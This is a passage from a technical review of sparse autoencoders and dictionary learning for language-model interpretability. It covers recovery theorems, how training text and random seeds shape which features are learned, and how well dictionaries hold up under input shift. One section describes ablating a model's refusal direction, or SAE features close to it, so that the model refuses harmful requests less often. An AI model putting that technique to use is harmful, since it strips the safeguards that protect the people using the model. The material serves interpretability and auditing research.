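Garfinkle and Hillar showed that far fewer combinations can be enough. Besides some regularity, their result requires that the combinations containing any given feature have only that feature in common. If nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid, with three active at a time, the three rows and three columns are enough, because each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column. That is six of the 84 possible combinations. So training text need not contain every combination that will occur in deployment, but it must include each concept without the concepts that usually appear with it. Each of the six combinations still needs many samples, 169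 in their general construction.

Their result also holds with noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise. The dictionary can also be somewhat too large. In the grid example, each surplus entry removes one feature from the guarantee, so a dictionary of eleven entries is guaranteed to contain at least seven of the nine true directions. A dictionary with too few entries can't reproduce the samples closely enough for the theorem to apply. This makes the theorem hard to use in interpretability, because nobody knows how many concepts a language model has.

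These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for learning to succeed. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a dictionary was learned from ordinary image patches that a random projection had compressed to half their size. The dictionary looked like noise, but correlating its feature strengths with the original patches revealed the familiar oriented stripes. The method had found much the same features from compressed data, even though the patches weren't chosen to meet the conditions of a theorem.

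### Do sparse autoencoders meet the conditions?

Nobody can check the restricted isometry property for every combination of features in a large SAE. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore require it only for features that are active on pairs of inputs from the training distribution. They also assume that no two features always occur together and that, for each feature, some pairs of inputs share that feature and no other. They prove that, under these conditions, two SAEs trained on the same distribution will learn nearly the same directions and strengths if their reconstruction error is also low. Ordinary SAEs often fail to reach this agreement between training runs. It is a weaker goal than finding the model's true concepts, but researchers can measure it.

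The relaxed condition is less useful under shift than the original because, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, their guarantee holds only for a particular distribution of signals. New inputs may activate combinations of features that never occurred in training, and the relaxed condition allows the directions of those features to be nearly linearly dependent.

There is only partial evidence that SAEs satisfy the restricted isometry property, even on the training distribution. Nelson and colleagues score how much the dictionary distorts groups of features that respond to the same input, where 0 means the features are at right angles. A standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model, scored 0.183, while 80 random directions in the same 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. A version of the SAE that allows negative feature strengths and was trained with a penalty on this distortion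 scored 0.114. However, the score is an average, and the property depends on the worst case.

The theory also assumes that the encoder can find the right strengths. Nelson and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. An encoder that computes the strengths in one step, as in ordinary SAEs, left a reconstruction error of 0.318, while one that revises them over five steps left an error of 0.001. This fits the formulas above, because 768 is between the roughly 185 dimensions they give for nonlinear recovery and the roughly 2,000 they give for a linear readout. On Pythia's activations, the extra steps reduced the error only from 0.179 to 0.148, possibly because real activations are not sums of so few directions or because training failed to find the directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute more of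 the problem to the dictionary than to the encoder, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong in their experiments with unseen combinations of concepts.

SAEs are probably also too small to hold every concept, which the older theorems don't allow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result for this case. Let pᵢ be the share of training inputs on which concept i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the m most common. A dictionary of m features recovers concept i, approximately, if

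pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. In other words, a concept must be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. If the concepts' shares fall off as 1/i², the number of concepts that meet this requirement grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary must be 100 times larger to be sure of ten times as many. In simulations the dictionaries recovered many more concepts than the theorem promises.

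The result depends on three strong assumptions. The model's activations must be sparse sums of well-separated directions, each concept must sometimes occur without each of the others, and the SAE's loss must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Peng and colleagues consider the last assumption realistic, but nobody has proved that SAE training achieves it. Even if all three hold, the shares pᵢ come from the training data, so the result guarantees nothing about a concept that is rare in training but common in deployment.

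### What a low error on fresh samples promises

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee that needs no true dictionary at all. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, ask whether a dictionary that reconstructs its training samples well will do as well on unseen samples from the same source. They scale every signal to length 1 and choose the best strengths for each signal, subject to a limit λ on their total absolute value. With N independent training samples, their bound is

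average error on new samples ≤ average error on training samples + √(dm ln(4λ√N) / 2N)

plus two terms that are tiny when N is large. It holds with high probability for all dictionaries of m features at once, so it doesn't matter how someone found the one in use.

For an SAE the size of Nelson and colleagues' (768 dimensions, 4,096 features, 512 million training tokens), the added term is about 0.21 when λ is 10. An empty reconstruction has an error of 1 on this scale, so the bound is loose but not vacuous. The bound doesn't strictly apply to an SAE, because a trained encoder may not find the best strengths and neighboring tokens are not independent samples.

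Vainsencher and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for a fixed number k of active features, which requires the features' directions to be nearly perpendicular. For any feature, the absolute cosines between its direction and those of any k − 1 others must add up to less than 1. With k = 40, their average absolute cosine must be below 1/39, or about 0.026. Random directions in 768 dimensions average about 0.029, so even a dictionary of random directions would fail this requirement.

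Both versions bound an average error, so, like added loss, they guarantee little about rare concepts. A low error also doesn't show that the dictionary's features are the ones the model itself uses.

Most importantly, the new samples must come from the same distribution as the training samples. For example, the two-feature dictionary in three dimensions has no error on new samples whose third entry is zero, but it captures none of an activation that points along the third dimension. More training data from the original distribution would not have revealed this failure.

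### When the learned direction is slightly off

A dictionary can also have a direction for the right concept that is slightly off. Radar engineers face a similar problem when they look for the frequencies in a signal. They often assume that the signal is a sum of a few frequencies from a fixed grid, but real frequencies fall between the grid points. *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing* (Chi, Scharf and colleagues, 2011) shows that representing a single off-grid frequency takes many grid frequencies, so a signal with a very sparse description no longer appears sparse. The paper's bounds on the resulting error grow linearly with both the mismatch and the size of the grid, and making the grid finer does not remove the problem.

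The same thing happens with activations. Suppose one concept is active at strength 1, and the dictionary's direction for it is 20 degrees off. The reconstruction error is smallest when the feature activates at strength cos 20° ≈ 0.94. The remaining error is perpendicular to the feature's direction and has length sin 20° ≈ 0.34, so its squared length is 12% of the activation's squared length. The feature still detects the concept nearly perfectly.

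The dictionary can remove the error only by using other features. Suppose it has four more, at right angles to the first and to each other, and each at 60 degrees to the error. To make the reconstruction exact, all four must be active, each at strength 0.34 × cos 60° ≈ 0.17. Five features are then active where the model has one active concept, and four of them are spurious. A TopK SAE has to select k features, so it may well activate these four. A threshold could keep them off, but only while the concept is weak, because their strength grows with the concept's. If the concept had strength 10, each spurious feature would reach 1.7.

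*General Deviants* (Herman and Strohmer, 2009) analyzes in general how errors in a dictionary's directions affect recovery. Earlier work assumed that recovery uses the correct directions and that all noise is additive. An error in the directions acts as multiplicative noise, which grows with the signal. A strong concept with a slightly wrong direction can therefore cause more confusion than a weak one with a badly wrong direction.

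Such an error can stay hidden until the inputs change. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for both. Suppose the two concepts have directions at right angles, and "sidewalk" always appears with "tree" in the training data, at 36% of the tree's strength. A single feature that points 20 degrees away from "tree", toward "sidewalk", reconstructs every training example perfectly. When a tree appears alone, the feature leaves an error of 12%. Its reconstruction also includes "sidewalk" at 32% of the tree's strength, so any later layer that responds to sidewalks would receive a false signal.

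Angles like these also affect how we should interpret evidence that dictionaries agree. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, using vectors that two models compute for whole passages, and found that 26–59% of the feature directions had a match in the other dictionary. The median for principal components was only 1%, which supports the idea that dictionaries converge on shared concepts. But Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. At that angle, one direction captures only about half of the other's squared length.

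### Moving the dictionary along with the data

Computer vision researchers ran into the same problem when cameras saw faces from new angles. Qiu, Patel and colleagues (2012), in *Domain Adaptive Dictionary Learning*, responded by making the dictionary a function of the viewing conditions. If θ is the angle of the head, the dictionary is F(θ), and every entry of every direction is a polynomial in θ. They start from photographs of the same faces at several angles, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and minimize

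‖Y₁ − F(θ₁)X‖² + ‖Y₂ − F(θ₂)X‖² + …

with a limit on the number of active features per face. The strengths X are the same at every angle, so only the directions may change. Learning takes two steps. A standard dictionary method first finds the shared strengths and a dictionary for each angle, and a direct calculation then fits the polynomials to those dictionaries. For a new photograph, they search for the angle whose dictionary reconstructs it best. They can then keep the strengths, switch to the dictionary for θ = 0, and obtain a frontal view of the face.

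They tested this on a dataset of 68 people, learning a separate function for each person from five head angles between −62 and 66 degrees. The frontal views they computed from four other angles were close to the real ones, and clearly better than those from a similar method based on principal components. However, all four test angles lay between training angles, so the result shows that the method can interpolate, which is much easier than extending a dictionary beyond the training range. Higher-degree polynomials sometimes did better, but for faces turned by 44 degrees, performance collapsed once the degree exceeded seven.

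The method assumes that researchers have the same signals under several conditions, each described by a few known numbers. It also assumes that directions move smoothly with those numbers while the features active on each signal stay the same. *Dictionary-based Domain Adaptation Methods for the Re-identification of Faces*, a later chapter by Qiu, Ni and Chellappa, describes a method that doesn't require matched photographs. It reconstructs the new data with the old dictionary, adjusts the directions to reduce the remaining error while penalizing large moves, and repeats both steps until the moves become small. This still assumes a smooth path from the old data to the new. The number of features stays fixed, and no term in the procedure keeps a feature's meaning constant while its direction moves. That may be harmless for recognizing faces, but an interpretability researcher who has labeled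 a feature needs the label to remain accurate after the direction changes.

In *Cross-Domain Visual Recognition via Domain Adaptive Dictionary Learning*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) relax the assumption that everything changes together. They learn one dictionary for what the old and new data share, and separate dictionaries for what is specific to each step between them.

For language models, fine-tuning comes closest to the setting of the 2012 method, because researchers can run the same text through the old and new models to get matched activations. They can't get such pairs when the inputs change from, say, web pages to legal filings, because the texts have different content. Legal filings may also involve concepts for which the old dictionary has no direction to adjust.

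## Does the training text decide which concepts a language-model dictionary contains?

Peng and colleagues' result guarantees a feature only for concepts that are common enough in the training text. If rarer concepts are usually missing from the dictionary, researchers who choose the text also choose which concepts they can find, often without meaning to.

Since an SAE's loss is an average over tokens, a new feature lowers it by

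(share of tokens on which its concept is active) × (error the feature removes on each of them).

Suppose a concept adds a component of squared length 4 to the activation on each token where it occurs, and giving the concept its own feature would reduce the squared reconstruction error on that token by 4. If the concept occurs on one token in a million of web text, the feature lowers the average error on web text by 0.000004. If it occurs on one token in a hundred of chat text, the feature lowers the average error there by 0.04, which is 10,000 times as much.

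Suppose the dictionary has room for only one more feature, and the rival concept is a kind of punctuation that adds a squared length of 1 on one token in 10,000 of either text. A feature for the punctuation is worth 0.0001, which is 25 times as much as a feature for the first concept on web text, but only 1/400 as much on chat text. The model, including any use it makes of the first concept, is the same in both cases. The calculation also leaves out each feature's effect on the model's output, so a strong direction that later layers don't use can take the place of a weak direction that makes the model refuse a request.

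Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this argument into a formula. Let pᵢ be the share of activations in which concept i is active, nᵢ the number of features that the dictionary devotes to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss that remains when it is active. Training then has to divide N features among the concepts so as to minimize

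p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + ….

In the simplest case, every concept is a single direction with the same strength. Giving a concept a feature reduces its contribution to the loss from 1 to the sparsity penalty alone, and a second feature for the same concept reduces it no further. The best dictionary of N features therefore gives one to each of the N most common concepts. This assumes that the concepts' directions are at right angles, that each feature serves only one concept, and that training finds the best way to divide features among concepts. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the first two assumptions fail in practice.

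Common concepts may also take more than one feature each. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, which needs two dimensions, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of features, each covering a shorter arc. They then simulated a dictionary of 100 million features in which the most common concept behaved like this, with its loss falling slowly as it gained features. The dictionary covered only 3 million concepts. With one feature per concept, it could have covered concepts about 190 times rarer, given the frequencies they assumed. They don't know whether real SAEs waste features this way. In another test, where the points' distance from the center also varied, extra features soon stopped helping.

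### Rare words in the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, researchers trained dictionaries of one million, four million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and checked which concepts they contained. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They then looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely or not at all lacked one.

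The required frequency depended on the size of the dictionary. A concept had an even chance of being in the dictionary when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of active features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion active features to have an even chance of being included. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were ever active.

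These results fit the frequency argument, but they can't show whether the dictionary's training text or the model's is responsible. The two were very similar, so a word that was rare in the dictionary's training text was also rare in Claude's, and Claude may have learned a less distinct direction for it. A missing feature also doesn't prove that the dictionary has lost the information. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even if the dictionary had no single feature for it.

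### Two dictionaries for one model

To separate the text's influence from the model's, one has to keep the model fixed and change only the text the dictionary is trained on. Researchers did this in 2024 with Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which has half a billion parameters, and looked for a concept they could define in advance.

That concept was the refusal direction, calculated from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. It is the model's average activation at the last token of the harmful instructions minus its average at the last token of the harmless ones. The direction affects what the model does, because a chat model refuses harmful requests far less often when researchers remove it from the model's activations.

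They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations between people and various chatbots. They put each Pile document into the model's chat format, as if it were a user's instruction, so the datasets differed more in content than in layout. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained with the same settings on activations from the same middle layer, using 400 million tokens each. The table shows how each SAE performed on both kinds of text.

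| Training text | Test text | Active features (L0) | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 |

Each SAE did worse on the other's text, even though it used more features there. The web SAE left about 30% more of the variance unexplained than the chat SAE on chat text, and the chat SAE left about 35% more unexplained than the web SAE on web text. These figures come from only 20 samples of 2,048 tokens per test, but the pattern is what one would expect. Someone who saw only this table might still consider the web SAE good enough for studying a chatbot.

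For the refusal direction, the gap was much larger. The researchers replaced the activations for the 64 pairs with each SAE's reconstructions and recalculated the direction. The chat SAE's version was much closer to the original. Each recalculated direction is a weighted sum of feature directions, where a feature's weight is the difference between its average strength on harmful and on harmless instructions. The researchers then kept only the features with the largest weights and adjusted those weights to fit the original direction. One feature from the chat SAE approximated it better than 32 features from the web SAE.

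The web SAE's features would also have misled anyone trying to explain a refusal. In the chat SAE, the two features with the largest positive weights were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal would begin. In the web SAE, the top feature was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. These two features may have been active because their directions overlapped with a direction missing from the dictionary, as with the "legal citations" feature in the three-dimensional example.

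To test whether these features affect refusal, the researchers took the feature closest to the refusal direction in each SAE and removed its direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the web feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The web feature seemed to represent harm in general and was often active on words like "bomb" or "terrorists". That fits the frequency argument, since web text often mentions harmful things but rarely includes requests for a chatbot's help with them. These results don't show whether such features reliably detect harmful requests in unfamiliar settings.

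To test whether the SAE's training text mattered more than the version of the model, the researchers trained two more SAEs on activations from the base model, Qwen before chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. So the base model probably already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and the SAE needed text with enough of these requests.

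This is good evidence that text can matter a lot, but it is one case. The model is very small by current standards, and the experiment covered one layer, one SAE design and one concept. The researchers didn't train a larger SAE on the web text, which might have learned a feature for refusal. We also don't know from this experiment how rare harmful requests were in the web text, so we can't use it to test the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. A specialized dictionary is an obvious remedy when researchers know which concept they are looking for, but an auditor searching for unknown behavior wouldn't know which text to add.

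The comparison also used only one SAE for each combination of text and model version, so part of the gap could be luck. Two SAEs trained on chat text, one for each model version, beat the SAE trained on web text with the chat model, so luck is a less likely explanation. To judge how much less likely, we need to know how much SAEs vary when the training text stays the same.

### Same text, different features

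The concepts in a dictionary vary a lot even when the training text is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. The SAEs in each pair differed only in the seed, a number that determines their random starting weights.

To compare two SAEs, they paired each feature in one with a single feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They did this once with the encoder's templates and once with the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both. The share of such features was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, but only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Adding more SAEs only slowly reduced the number of features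 without a partner. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no partner in any of the other eight.

Many unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the feature was active with 87% accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short strings inside longer words. So if an auditor finds no feature for a concept in one dictionary, the training text may still have contained the concept often enough for another run to learn it.

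The frequency argument would predict much the same features in every run if training always found the best dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve. Frequency still plays a part, since the features that were active least often tended to have no partner, while the most frequently active ones had partners in all eight other SAEs. Between these extremes the pattern was irregular, and many unshared features were active more often than features found in all the SAEs.

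TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The refusal experiment used ReLU SAEs, so variation between seeds is a weaker objection to it than the 30% figure suggests.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effect of changing the random seed with the effect of changing the training text. It uses TopK SAEs with 12,288 features on GPT-2 small, and counts a feature as matched if some feature in the other SAE points in nearly the same direction. About 55% of the features matched when only the seed changed, but only 6% to 29% matched when the text changed instead. The share was lowest between synthetic short stories and a large web collection, and highest between the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections that most readers would consider similar.

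These figures come from one small model and mostly from single pairs of SAEs. Several features could also match the same one, which inflates the overlap compared with one-to-one matching. Even so, changing the training text made a bigger difference than changing the seed in every comparison at this dictionary size.

### How much text does a dictionary need?

The amount of training text matters as well as its type. A concept that occurs on one token in a million appears about five times in 5 million tokens and about 500 times in 500 million, so a short training run may include very few examples of it.

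Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active features over a batch of tokens. For these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%.

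On the usual measure of reconstruction, which is based on added loss, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.7 percentage points worse than those trained on 500 million. Researchers who stopped training once this score leveled off would therefore have stopped long before the individual features settled.

A less strict comparison makes the small dictionaries look better. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features. But two features can be each other's best available match and still have little in common. In one ReLU SAE, a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was matched with a feature in the larger run that responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

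Even two full-length runs with different seeds may not agree on most of their features. Judging by Paulo and Belrose's results, 29% could therefore be closer to the practical maximum for this kind of SAE than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a smaller sample should eventually yield the same features as a larger one, but only if training finds the best dictionary and the data allow only one. The differences between seeds are a reason to doubt that both conditions hold.

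They also changed how they selected activations from the same text. Random selection preserves each concept's frequency on average. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks the activation most unlike those already chosen, which favors unusual ones. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average length of the selected activations by 29%. Across all their models and settings, the resulting features scored higher for interpretability in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was usually worse. So a concept's frequency in the text is only a rough guide to what an SAE learns, because the SAE trains on whatever activations researchers select.

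### Do different features cover the same space?

Two dictionaries can have different features and still contain much the same information, just as map axes running north and east can describe the same positions as axes running northeast and northwest. If dictionaries differ only in this way, the low rates of matching features exaggerate how much their information differs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the best evidence for this view. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with the same text but different seeds, and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. In their main setup, about 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). With more training text, the unstable share fell at first but leveled off at around 8%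 by 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features mattered less on average. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. To correct for the difference in activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

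The unstable features rarely reappeared from one SAE to another, but together they covered much the same space. The main directions of this space in one SAE accounted for the unstable features of a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with artificial activations, which they built in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of them lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided up the plane differently.

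This explains some of the variation between seeds, although Gerasimov and colleagues note that they haven't shown that it explains every unstable feature. By their measure, the unstable features also took up the equivalent of 59–65% of GPT-2's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and a subspace that covers most of the dimensions is much easier to recover than a plane.

Unstable features have a small average effect, but they could still matter for rare, dangerous behavior. A dictionary can also cover much of the right space without giving researchers a short or accurate explanation. In the refusal experiment, the web SAE had 32,768 directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so enough of its features could almost certainly add up to the refusal direction. But 32 of them did worse than a single feature from the chat SAE, and the labels of the most important ones had little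 to do with refusal. Similarly, SAEs trained on different web collections reconstructed each other's text well, with explained variance close to 1, but their added loss was two to three times as high as on their own text.

### Concepts that come from the text alone

A dictionary can also pick up concepts from the training text that the model never learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Different words still produce different activations in such a network, and an SAE can find patterns in them. Descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly for interpretability, so a clear label is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

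Comparing seeds was more informative. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, many features reappeared across seeds for the trained GPT-2, but few did for the random one. A feature that keeps reappearing is therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned, but testing whether the model uses it would still require intervening on it.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to reduce dependence on outside text by training SAEs on text the model writes itself. The model receives only the start-of-sequence token and continues from there, so the training set follows the model's own distribution. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, SAEs trained this way agree more across seeds. For an auditor, though, the model's own text has the same weakness as web text, because a model that misbehaves only after an unusual trigger will rarely write that trigger unprompted.

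## Do shifted inputs move activations away from the directions a dictionary covers?

What a dictionary contains depends largely on its training text. The dictionary stays fixed in deployment, but new inputs may produce activations that point in other directions. Lim and colleagues argue that explanations get worse on unfamiliar inputs because the shift rotates the part of activation space in which the model is active, while the dictionary still describes the old part. They call this mismatch the faithfulness gap, prove two bounds on it and propose a repair that takes seconds. Their measurements show that activations move a long way on some inputs, but the evidence that this makes explanations worse is much weaker.

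### Defining the gap

Let h be a model's activation on a random input, written as a column of numbers. The second-moment matrix is the average

M = E[hhᵀ].

For any unit vector u, the energy along u is uᵀMu, the average squared component of the activations in that direction. The active subspace is the span of the r orthogonal directions with the most total energy. These directions are the top r eigenvectors of M, and their energies are its r largest eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λᵣ.

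Let Π_old be the projection onto the active subspace of the dictionary's training text. It keeps the part of an activation that lies in this subspace and removes the rest. Π_new does the same for the new inputs. The dictionary also gets a subspace of r dimensions, the ones in which its feature directions have the greatest total squared length, and Π_dec is the projection onto it. The faithfulness gap is

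Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are at right angles.

The first proposition concerns a dictionary whose subspace matches the active subspace of its training text. For such a dictionary,

Δ ≤ (2/γ) × ‖M_new − M_old‖,

where γ is the difference in energy between the weakest direction inside the old active subspace and the strongest one outside it. If these two hold almost the same energy, a small change in the inputs can swap them. (An early version of the paper has √2 in place of 2, which is too small for some shifts.)

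For the second proposition, let L(Π) be the average energy that a projection removes from the new activations. No subspace of r dimensions loses less than the new active subspace, so L(Π_dec) − L(Π_new) is the excess loss from using the wrong one. With all energies taken from the new inputs, and d the number of dimensions,

(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/2 × Δ² ≤ L(Π_dec) − L(Π_new) ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)/2 × Δ².

Suppose activations have two entries, with energy 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and let r = 1, so the active subspace is the first axis. On new inputs, the energies stay the same but the main axis rotates by 30 degrees. A dictionary that keeps the old axis loses 4 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 1.75, while the best axis loses 1, so the excess is 0.75. The gap between the old and new subspaces is √2 × sin 30° ≈ 0.71, and its square is 0.5. The second bound is exact here, since both sides equal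 (4 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 0.75. The first bound is looser, since the matrix changes by 2.12, which would allow a gap of 1.41, twice the actual one.

With more dimensions, the same gap can produce very different excess losses. Suppose the energies along three axes are 100, 2 and 1, and r = 2, so the active subspace is the plane of the first two axes. If the first axis of the dictionary's plane tilts 30 degrees toward the third axis, the excess loss is (100 − 1) × 0.25 = 24.75. If the second axis tilts instead, the excess loss is (2 − 1) × 0.25 = 0.25. The gap is 0.71 in both cases.

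In real language models, a single direction can hold almost all of the variance in a layer's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured about 97% in a middle layer of GPT-2 and 96% in Pythia-1.4B. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, often at only a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text lowered the share from 97% to 3%. The active subspace computed for a model can therefore depend heavily on which tokens are in the sample.

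### What the bounds leave out

Lim and colleagues use dictionaries with 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. For GPT-2 that means 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, enough to span the whole space, so the features can probably represent a shifted activation, though it may take many of them. The bounds cover only the loss from projecting activations onto the dictionary's r strongest dimensions, where r is sometimes as small as 4. An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations this way, so the bounds don't limit its actual reconstruction error.

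On ordinary text, the 64 strongest dimensions of the Pythia SAE lose roughly 100 times as much activation energy as the best 64 dimensions would. Yet replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises its prediction error by only 0.0246. Missing one dominant direction of the kind Delisle and Tan describe would be enough to produce the 100-fold difference in lost energy.

High energy in a direction also doesn't show that the model uses it. The conference abstract by Lim and colleagues describes the rotating subspace as the one "that the model actively uses", but the matrix M, like an SAE's loss, contains no information about later layers. The revised paper partly acknowledges this, noting that in an experiment on a small artificial network, the high-energy directions need not be the ones that affect the output.

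### How far do activations move?

The experiments cover transcoders and TopK SAEs for two models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, and three kinds of new input: web text from after the models' training cutoffs, financial filings, and prompts designed to induce hallucinations. Lim and colleagues report the gap Δ for r = 64, where its maximum is about 11.31. The table converts each gap to an overlap, 1 − Δ²/(2r), which is easier to interpret because it is 100% for identical subspaces and 0% for subspaces at right angles. The table also includes the average overlap for a randomly chosen subspace.

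| Dictionary | Original text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| Pythia transcoder | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-2 SAE | 26% | 26% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Pythia SAE | 23% | 19% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The geometric account fits the transcoders well. Newer web text makes little difference to GPT-2, while filings and hallucination prompts move the activation energy to largely different directions. This reflects the model as well as the dictionary, because the model's active subspaces also move. In the GPT-2 activations that the transcoder predicts, the active subspace for filings overlaps by only about 25% with the one for the original text.

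In the language models, the SAEs' strongest dimensions overlap by only about a quarter with the active subspace of ordinary text, so they don't meet the condition of the first proposition even before any shift. The shift lowers the overlap to roughly what chance would give. The condition did hold in the artificial network, where SAEs with at least four times as many features as dimensions had overlaps above 93%. Since the language-model SAEs reconstruct ordinary text well enough to add little loss, the overlap seems to be a poor measure of what an SAE can describe.

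A model can also behave in unfamiliar ways without unfamiliar activations. It might pursue a familiar goal in a situation where its developers didn't want it to, and every direction involved could have been active in the dictionary's training text. The gap would then be small, and it would give an auditor no reason to be alarmed or reassured.

### Rotating the dictionary

The proposed repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), needs about 2,000 unlabeled activations from the new inputs. It changes the decoder but not the encoder.

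1. Estimate M_new from the new activations and find its r strongest directions.
2. Reduce the feature directions to the dictionary's own r strongest dimensions, and rotate them onto the new active subspace. Many rotations would do this, and GAE picks the one that leaves the features closest to their old directions.
3. Run the old encoder on the new activations to get the feature strengths, then refit the decoder so that these strengths reproduce the activations as closely as possible. One penalty discourages directions outside the new active subspace, and another discourages moving away from the rotated ones.

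Because the strengths are fixed, step 3 can use a formula to find the best decoder without training. The whole procedure takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings. If the estimate of the new subspace is accurate, rotation is guaranteed to close the gap and reduce the projection loss by at least (λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/2 × Δ², though this guarantee doesn't cover the refit.

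The formula should worry anyone looking for rare behavior, because a feature that is never active on the sampled activations contributes no data to the refit and so keeps the direction that the rotation gave it. For the GPT-2 transcoder on financial filings, r was 4, so every feature that was inactive in that sample ended up in the same four dimensions, whatever its original direction. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the method discards any part of the dictionary outside its r strongest dimensions.

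GAE's scores still look impressive. On hallucination prompts, it reduced the GPT-2 transcoder's added loss from 0.0473 to 0.0014 and raised its nComp, the removal score for the top 32 features, from 0.737 to 0.963. GAE did best or tied for best in 33 of 36 comparisons across two models, two types of dictionary, three kinds of input and three metrics, even against dictionaries trained from scratch on the new text.

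Many of the winning margins are tiny, such as 1.885 against 1.880, and the main results have no error bars. For each kind of input, Lim and colleagues chose the settings from up to 700 combinations using added loss and nComp, two of the three metrics in the final comparison. They did this on separate prompts, which is legitimate, but it favors those two metrics. The added loss of 0.0014 is also sensitive to the number of activations. It rose to 0.0121 with 4,096 activations instead of 2,048, then fell to 0.0018 with 8,192.

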